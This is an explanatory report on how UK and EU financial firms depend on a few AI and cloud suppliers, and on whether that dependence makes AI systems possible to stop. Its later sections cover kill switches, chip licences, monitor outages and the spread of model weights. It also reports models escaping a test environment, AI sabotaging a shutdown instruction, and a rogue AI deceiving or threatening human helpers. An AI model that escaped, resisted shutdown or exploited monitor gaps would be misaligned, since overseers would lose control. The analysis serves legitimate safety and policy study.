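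The joint statement that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued in May 2026 is mostly about cyberattacks. It warns that leading AI models already outperform skilled practitioners at cyber tasks, and work faster and more cheaply. It says firms should know which outside software and services, including open-source code, connect to their networks. They should also fix security flaws faster and be able to recover quickly. The statement sets no new expectations and doesn't discuss losing access to an AI model. The FCA came closer to addressing that risk in October. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), it expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and understand their reliance on any single model.

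### Many firms, few suppliers

Financial stability bodies worry that one supplier's failure could affect many firms at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that reliance on a few suppliers of AI models and infrastructure could put the whole financial system at risk. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, reached similar conclusions. In December 2026, Denis Beau of the Bank of France said that a single disruption could affect many institutions and threaten the financial system.

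The 2026 survey suggests that reliance on a few suppliers is growing. The three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported, up from 44% in 2024, and the three largest cloud suppliers for 79%, up from 73%, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms rated as most important, up from 35%, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the survey's respondents and questions changed between the two years. Most of the detailed results also come from only 105 firms.

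Counting relationships also doesn't show whether firms can switch suppliers when a model fails. Suppose that 100 banks each rely on one of three models, divided about equally. If one model fails, about 33 banks have trouble. If every bank instead has contracts with all three suppliers and can switch between them, the same failure might stop none of them. The three suppliers account for 100% of relationships in both cases. To tell these situations apart, a regulator would need to know each firm's main model, any tested backup and the data centres where both run. The Financial Stability Board reported in 2025 that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and had trouble judging how critical a particular AI service was.

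Incident reports provide some of the missing evidence. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, about 29% of which began with failures at outside suppliers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. These figures cover every kind of technology, so they don't show how often an AI supplier was the cause.

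### What a firm can't find out by itself

One objection to this mapping is that a firm can't see its supplier's suppliers. An example is the Memphis computing centre that Grok and Claude probably shared when both failed on 3 September 2026. In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% reported it for systems from outside. Sheh and Geappen write that most makers of large models allow little or no tracing of their supply chains.

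A bank can plan for losing its model without knowing why it might fail, because its rules and reviewers work the same way whatever the cause. It needs to know more when it chooses a second supplier, because the two suppliers might share a data centre. The bank can look for signs of a shared dependency in its own outage records. Two independent services that are each available 99.5% of the time should be down together for only minutes a year, so several hours of overlap would suggest a shared cause. This method finds only causes that have already led to an outage. Regulators can ask designated suppliers about their dependencies directly, and Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* describes a January 2026 agreement to share this information. They can't use these powers on an AI model company until they have designated it.

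Another objection is that firms can each make a sensible choice and still leave the sector more exposed. Suppose ten banks can choose between model A, which is down for 8.8 hours a year, and models B and C, which are each down for 43.8. Every bank picks A, so all ten lose their model at once for 8.8 hours a year. If four used A, three used B and three used C, all ten would almost never lose their models at once, but the average bank would be without its model for about 30 hours a year. No bank would volunteer to use B or C, and a regulator that forced some banks to do so would make those banks' service worse.

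Every bank would do better to use A and keep B as a tested backup. If A and B fail independently, both are down together for less than three minutes a year. However, B then needs enough capacity for all ten banks at once, which no bank can check alone. A regulator could ask B's owner how many banks are relying on it, and run an exercise in which they all switch to B on the same day. Form3, one of the companies the Treasury designated in November, already runs its payment system on several clouds at once.

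Lists of dependencies also go out of date. A programmer can connect a new model in an afternoon, and a supplier can change the version behind an existing connection without telling anyone. A firm can keep its list current by building it from network logs and bills instead of an annual questionnaire, and by issuing all access keys from one office, which gives that office a record of every program that calls a model. These methods still miss AI inside software from other companies, so contracts need to require those companies to report it. Regularly switching off services to see what fails reveals some of the remaining dependencies.

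Even an accurate list of dependencies may not show that the contents of one have changed. Sheh and Geappen explain that some large training datasets are only lists of web links. If a website's registration lapses, an attacker can buy the address and change what the next user of the dataset downloads, without changing any link on the list.

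## Does depending on outside infrastructure make an AI system easier to stop?

Depending on outside infrastructure makes an AI system easier to stop as long as the system runs in a few data centres that people can find and are willing to switch off. It helps much less once copies have spread to thousands of private computers, or once hospitals and banks can't work without the system.

The hope that people could always stop a dangerous AI system rests on an argument with four premises:

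1. AI systems need electricity, chips, networks and people.
2. People control these things and can withdraw them.
3. Withdrawal would work quickly and reach every copy.
4. Society could bear the loss of the system.

If all four conditions hold, people can stop the system. There is good evidence that AI systems need outside supplies and that people can cut those supplies off. Google's London site lost power about seven minutes after a cable failed, and in March 2026 firefighters in the United Arab Emirates cut off both the mains and the generators of an AWS data centre. It is much less certain that a cut would reach every copy of a system, or that society could tolerate the disruption.

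The argument also depends on someone recognising the danger in time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who or what was behind the attack.

### Could the machines run without people?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long a data centre would run unattended, so an estimate has to start from its parts. The chips would last longest, since only about 4% would fail in a year. But if each copy of a model needed 64 particular chips, only about 7% of the copies would be intact after a year, and software would have to regroup the surviving chips.

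Power and cooling would fail much sooner. The cooling at Google's Dutch site, for example, recovered from a voltage dip only after staff had switched the pumps to manual. An unattended site would last until the first fault of this kind. If such faults struck each site at random, once a year on average, about four sites in ten would still be running after a year, provided the grid kept working. The grid would probably fail first, since power stations and control rooms need staff too.

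Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that swings in power demand are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. Sites with AI chips therefore need more maintenance, and they may have fewer people on hand to do it. A consultant told IEEE Spectrum that a data centre might once have had 60 engineers but now needs six, with outside specialists doing more of the critical maintenance.

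An AI system that needs people to keep it running can't get rid of them without eventually failing. Waiting for its machines to break down would still be a slow way to stop a dangerous system. In January 2026, Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence. AI systems would be self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do all this.

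In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, disagree by decades about when AI will no longer need humans. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years. He argues that a robot is no use if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. Chip factories also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so if all their workers vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting production might take decades. Cotra replies that chip production can't keep up with demand, so companies have a strong motive to train AI on these tasks.

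Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI system would need if it directed them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests thousands might be enough, while Lee guesses tens of millions. The number matters more for stopping a system than the date when AI becomes fully self-sufficient. An AI system could hardly deceive or threaten tens of millions of helpers without some of them refusing, but it might manage a few thousand. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world while they still relied on people for physical work. Dependence on human labour is a safeguard only if the workers know what they are supporting and are free to stop.

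### Reaching every copy

If only one company holds a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, that company can stop every copy at once. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, its customers had no other source for them. If several cloud companies host a model, stopping it requires each of them to act.

Officials can also cut the power, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that they have to cut the backup supply as well as the mains. Outsiders could check that the site had shut down by measuring its power draw or perhaps by taking thermal images. Some AI companies are planning data centres that generate their own electricity, though Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors have little information about how reliable these will be. A grid operator can't switch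 off an off-grid site, so officials would have to shut down its generators or cut off its fuel.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider an AI system relatively straightforward to shut down if it is confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down if it has spread to personal computers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development.

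An AI model can spread quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, is a 500-gigabyte file, which a one-gigabit connection can send in 67 minutes. A shutdown order that takes a day to arrange could come too late. Running the copy would require at least 16 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Few households have those, but many companies and universities do, and smaller models run on a single laptop.

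People already hold many copies of the AI models that anyone can download. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. Many of those were repeats, but no order could recall the files. Today's downloadable models don't seem dangerous enough to need a worldwide shutdown. If a later model were that dangerous, cutting off power and chips to a few companies would not be enough to shut it down.

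Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do alone against a dangerous AI system that had already spread around the world. One option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may offer similar protection. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

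Vermeer's other options are to shut down the internet or to release a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. An internet shutdown would cut off essential services and would probably be incomplete, because the network has many alternative routes. A hunter AI is speculative and might also get out of control. Vermeer concludes that no existing technical option is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention more important. The study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so its conclusion doesn't apply to a system that is still in a few known buildings.

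### Could society bear the loss?

An organisation can have both the legal right and the physical means to stop a system and still find stopping it too disruptive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI failures might grow into catastrophes, gives this as one reason an off switch may not be enough. A hospital that no longer employs anyone who can schedule operations by hand would hesitate to turn off its scheduling system, even with good evidence that something was wrong with it.

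Cutting power to a whole data centre to stop an AI system also stops everything else running there, perhaps including a bank's record-keeping or a city's emergency dispatch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centres. Operators could also unplug only the AI servers.

A sudden stop would affect the grid too. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* describes an incident in which lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when a data centre disconnected. Suppose an emergency order covers sites that use 10,000 megawatts, and operators cut 500 megawatts at a time, waiting four minutes between cuts for the grid to settle. The last site would lose power 76 minutes after the first. Operators could stop the AI sooner by switching its chips to pointless calculations while they reduced the power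 gradually, but only if they still controlled the software on those chips.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two kinds of failure that withdrawing an AI model would cause. If fifty hospitals use the same model to decide which patients to see first, they all lose it together, which is a common-cause failure. If they then send patients to hospitals that never used the model, and those become overwhelmed, the failure has propagated. Trouble at all fifty hospitals on the same day is not evidence of propagation if they had the same supplier. Keeping a different model or a manual procedure in reserve protects against common-cause failure, while spare beds and limits on transfers protect against propagation.

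Sienicki and Sienicki add that expected losses sum to the same total whether or not failures coincide. If each of fifty hospitals loses its model for one day a year, and a day's loss does the same damage at each, the expected total is fifty hospital-days of damage in either case. But if all fifty lose it on the same day, they can't help one another, so each may suffer more than it would alone.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable, in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct errors. Jackson expects AI agents to make such systems more complicated and faster. Countries and companies that recover well from AI accidents could therefore end up ahead of those that adopted AI earlier.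 Barnett and colleagues recommend fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains so that a fault caused by AI doesn't spread.

Even a severe cascade would be a long way from human extinction, because people live in many places and conditions, and many would adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that anyone who predicts extinction from a cascade has to explain why intervention, survival and rebuilding would all fail. A society that hasn't recovered by some date may still recover later. Their analysis is conceptual and describes the evidence such a prediction would need, but provides neither that evidence nor probabilities. They also describe a slower danger, in which people hand over so many decisions that they lose the knowledge and organisation needed to take them back. This could happen without any outage, and a formal right to withdraw the system wouldn't prevent it.

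### Each extra copy is harder to stop

The extra copies that make a system reliable also make it harder to stop on purpose, because the service keeps running until every site stops.

Suppose each site can do the whole job and is available 99% of the time, and a stop order has a 95% chance of taking effect at each site within an hour. If the sites are independent, the results are:

| Sites | Time without service per year | Chance that every site stops within the hour |
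|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 95% |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 90% |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 86% |
| 10 | Effectively none | 60% |

Third and later sites add almost nothing to reliability in this example, but each one lowers the chance of a complete stop.

An operator can largely avoid this conflict by connecting all the sites to one stop command. If one site loses power or its chips break, the others can still keep the system running. But the command is a deliberate single point of failure, because a mistake or an attack that triggers it stops every copy, as a software fault common to every site would.

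The conflict also depends on what the backup replaces. More copies of a model make it harder to stop, but having another way to do its work makes stopping it less disruptive. A bank that can screen payments with its old rules can lose its AI model without leaving customers unpaid, so a regulator could order the model shut off with little disruption. The fallbacks and exit plans that financial regulators ask for therefore also make AI easier to stop. If the fallback is a second AI model, this is true only if the danger is confined to the first.

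### Chips and data centres as control points

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. Most such proposals work through chips, because governments can find chip factories and large data centres more easily than software. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of the methods, where "high" means there are no technological hurdles and "low" means there are not even working prototypes.

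| Method | What it could stop | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down chip factories under verification | Growth in computing power | High |
| Restrictions at data centres, such as kill switches for chips | Training and use at known sites | High |
| Controls built into chips | Use of those chips anywhere | Low |
| Limits on personal computers | Copies on private machines | Low |

Stopping chip production would be easy to verify, since advanced factories are large, expensive and few. It would barely affect existing AI systems, because chips wear out slowly. Barnett and colleagues think a production halt could delay dangerous AI by decades, but only if it came before the world had built enough chips for such AI.

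*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set amount of computation, either through export controls and licences or through hardware that enforces the limit. One form of hardware control is a chip that runs only while it holds a valid operating licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that chips that resist determined tampering may be hard to design.

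Licences also bring back the conflict between keeping AI systems running reliably and being able to stop them. Suppose each licence lasts 24 hours and chips renew it every hour. If the licensing service breaks down, the chips keep running for at least 23 hours, which gives engineers time to repair it. But if a government withholds licences to stop a dangerous system, the chips keep running for just as long. A one-hour licence would stop them within the hour, but an hour-long outage of the licensing service would then stop every AI service that runs on licensed chips. A separate cancellation message could stop the chips immediately if they were online to receive it.

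Lawmakers have proposed simpler powers. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, developers would have to be able to block requests to a model, reduce its computing power or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if, for example, a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, or its unintended behaviour caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Developers might also have to move customers to a backup or an earlier model, which would make losing the model less disruptive.

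The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that sell access to them and earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. It seems to leave out copies that people run from downloaded files, and it may also leave out models that a company uses only internally, such as the experimental ones that prompted the bill.

Critics object to the concentration of power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that the government is more likely to misuse the power than to use it to end an emergency, and that companies would do only the legal minimum. Barnett and colleagues concede that their own measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that controls on AI already in use would have to be even more invasive.

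A switch can also go off by mistake. Suppose one official holds it, with a 5% chance of being unable to act in an emergency and a 1% chance each year of pressing it on a false alarm. If three such officials hold it and any two must agree, the chance of failing to act falls to 0.7% and the chance of a mistaken stop to 0.03% a year. These figures assume the officials err independently, but one convincing false report could mislead all three. Someone trying to cause a national outage would have a strong reason to forge that report or steal the officials' keys.

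*Alex Sobel's amendment* would let British ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an emergency. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking models there would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is true of models that run abroad, but the power would still be useful if a dangerous system were running in a British data centre. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause that would create powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, including the power to inspect them and test their products.

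ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports an argument that British firms should reduce their reliance on foreign technology. If a country rents its AI from abroad, a foreign company or government can already shut it off.

### When a safeguard goes offline

Filters that block harmful requests and monitors that watch what AI agents do can have outages. The operator has to decide in advance whether the AI keeps running without them (failing open) or stops (failing closed).

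Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests an hour, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95 of those. The filter is available 99.9% of the time, so it is down for 8.8 hours a year. If the chatbot fails closed, meaning it stops answering while the filter is down, its users lose 8.8 hours of service. If it fails open and keeps answering, about 830 more harmful requests get through each year. The filter already misses about 44,000 a year when it is working, so failing open increases the total by less than 2%.

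The answer changes if attackers can tell when the filter is down. If they sent 100 times as many harmful requests during those hours, about 88,000 would get through, twice as many as in the rest of the year. But failing closed would let attackers shut down the chatbot for everyone by overloading its filter. For a chatbot whose worst answers do limited harm, failing open for a few minutes may be reasonable. For an agent that can move money or change a power station's settings, one mistake made while the monitor is down could do more damage than a day without the agent. An operator can also let the agent read and draft, but not act, during a monitor outage.

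Backups ordinarily belong in separate failure domains, but an AI should be unable to run unless its monitor is running. Otherwise, a fault in a database that the monitor uses and the AI doesn't can leave the AI working unwatched. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that seemingly separate safeguards can fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure or information.

An off switch can also fail by leaving a system running or by stopping it unnecessarily. If stopping a system requires sending it a message, a broken network leaves it running. Railway air brakes work the opposite way, with pressure in a pipe along the train holding the brakes off, so the train stops if the pipe breaks. An AI agent could work like the brakes, with permissions that expire every few minutes unless its operator's systems renew them. Every network fault longer than that would then interrupt the agent's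 work, and the operator would be under constant pressure to lengthen the interval.
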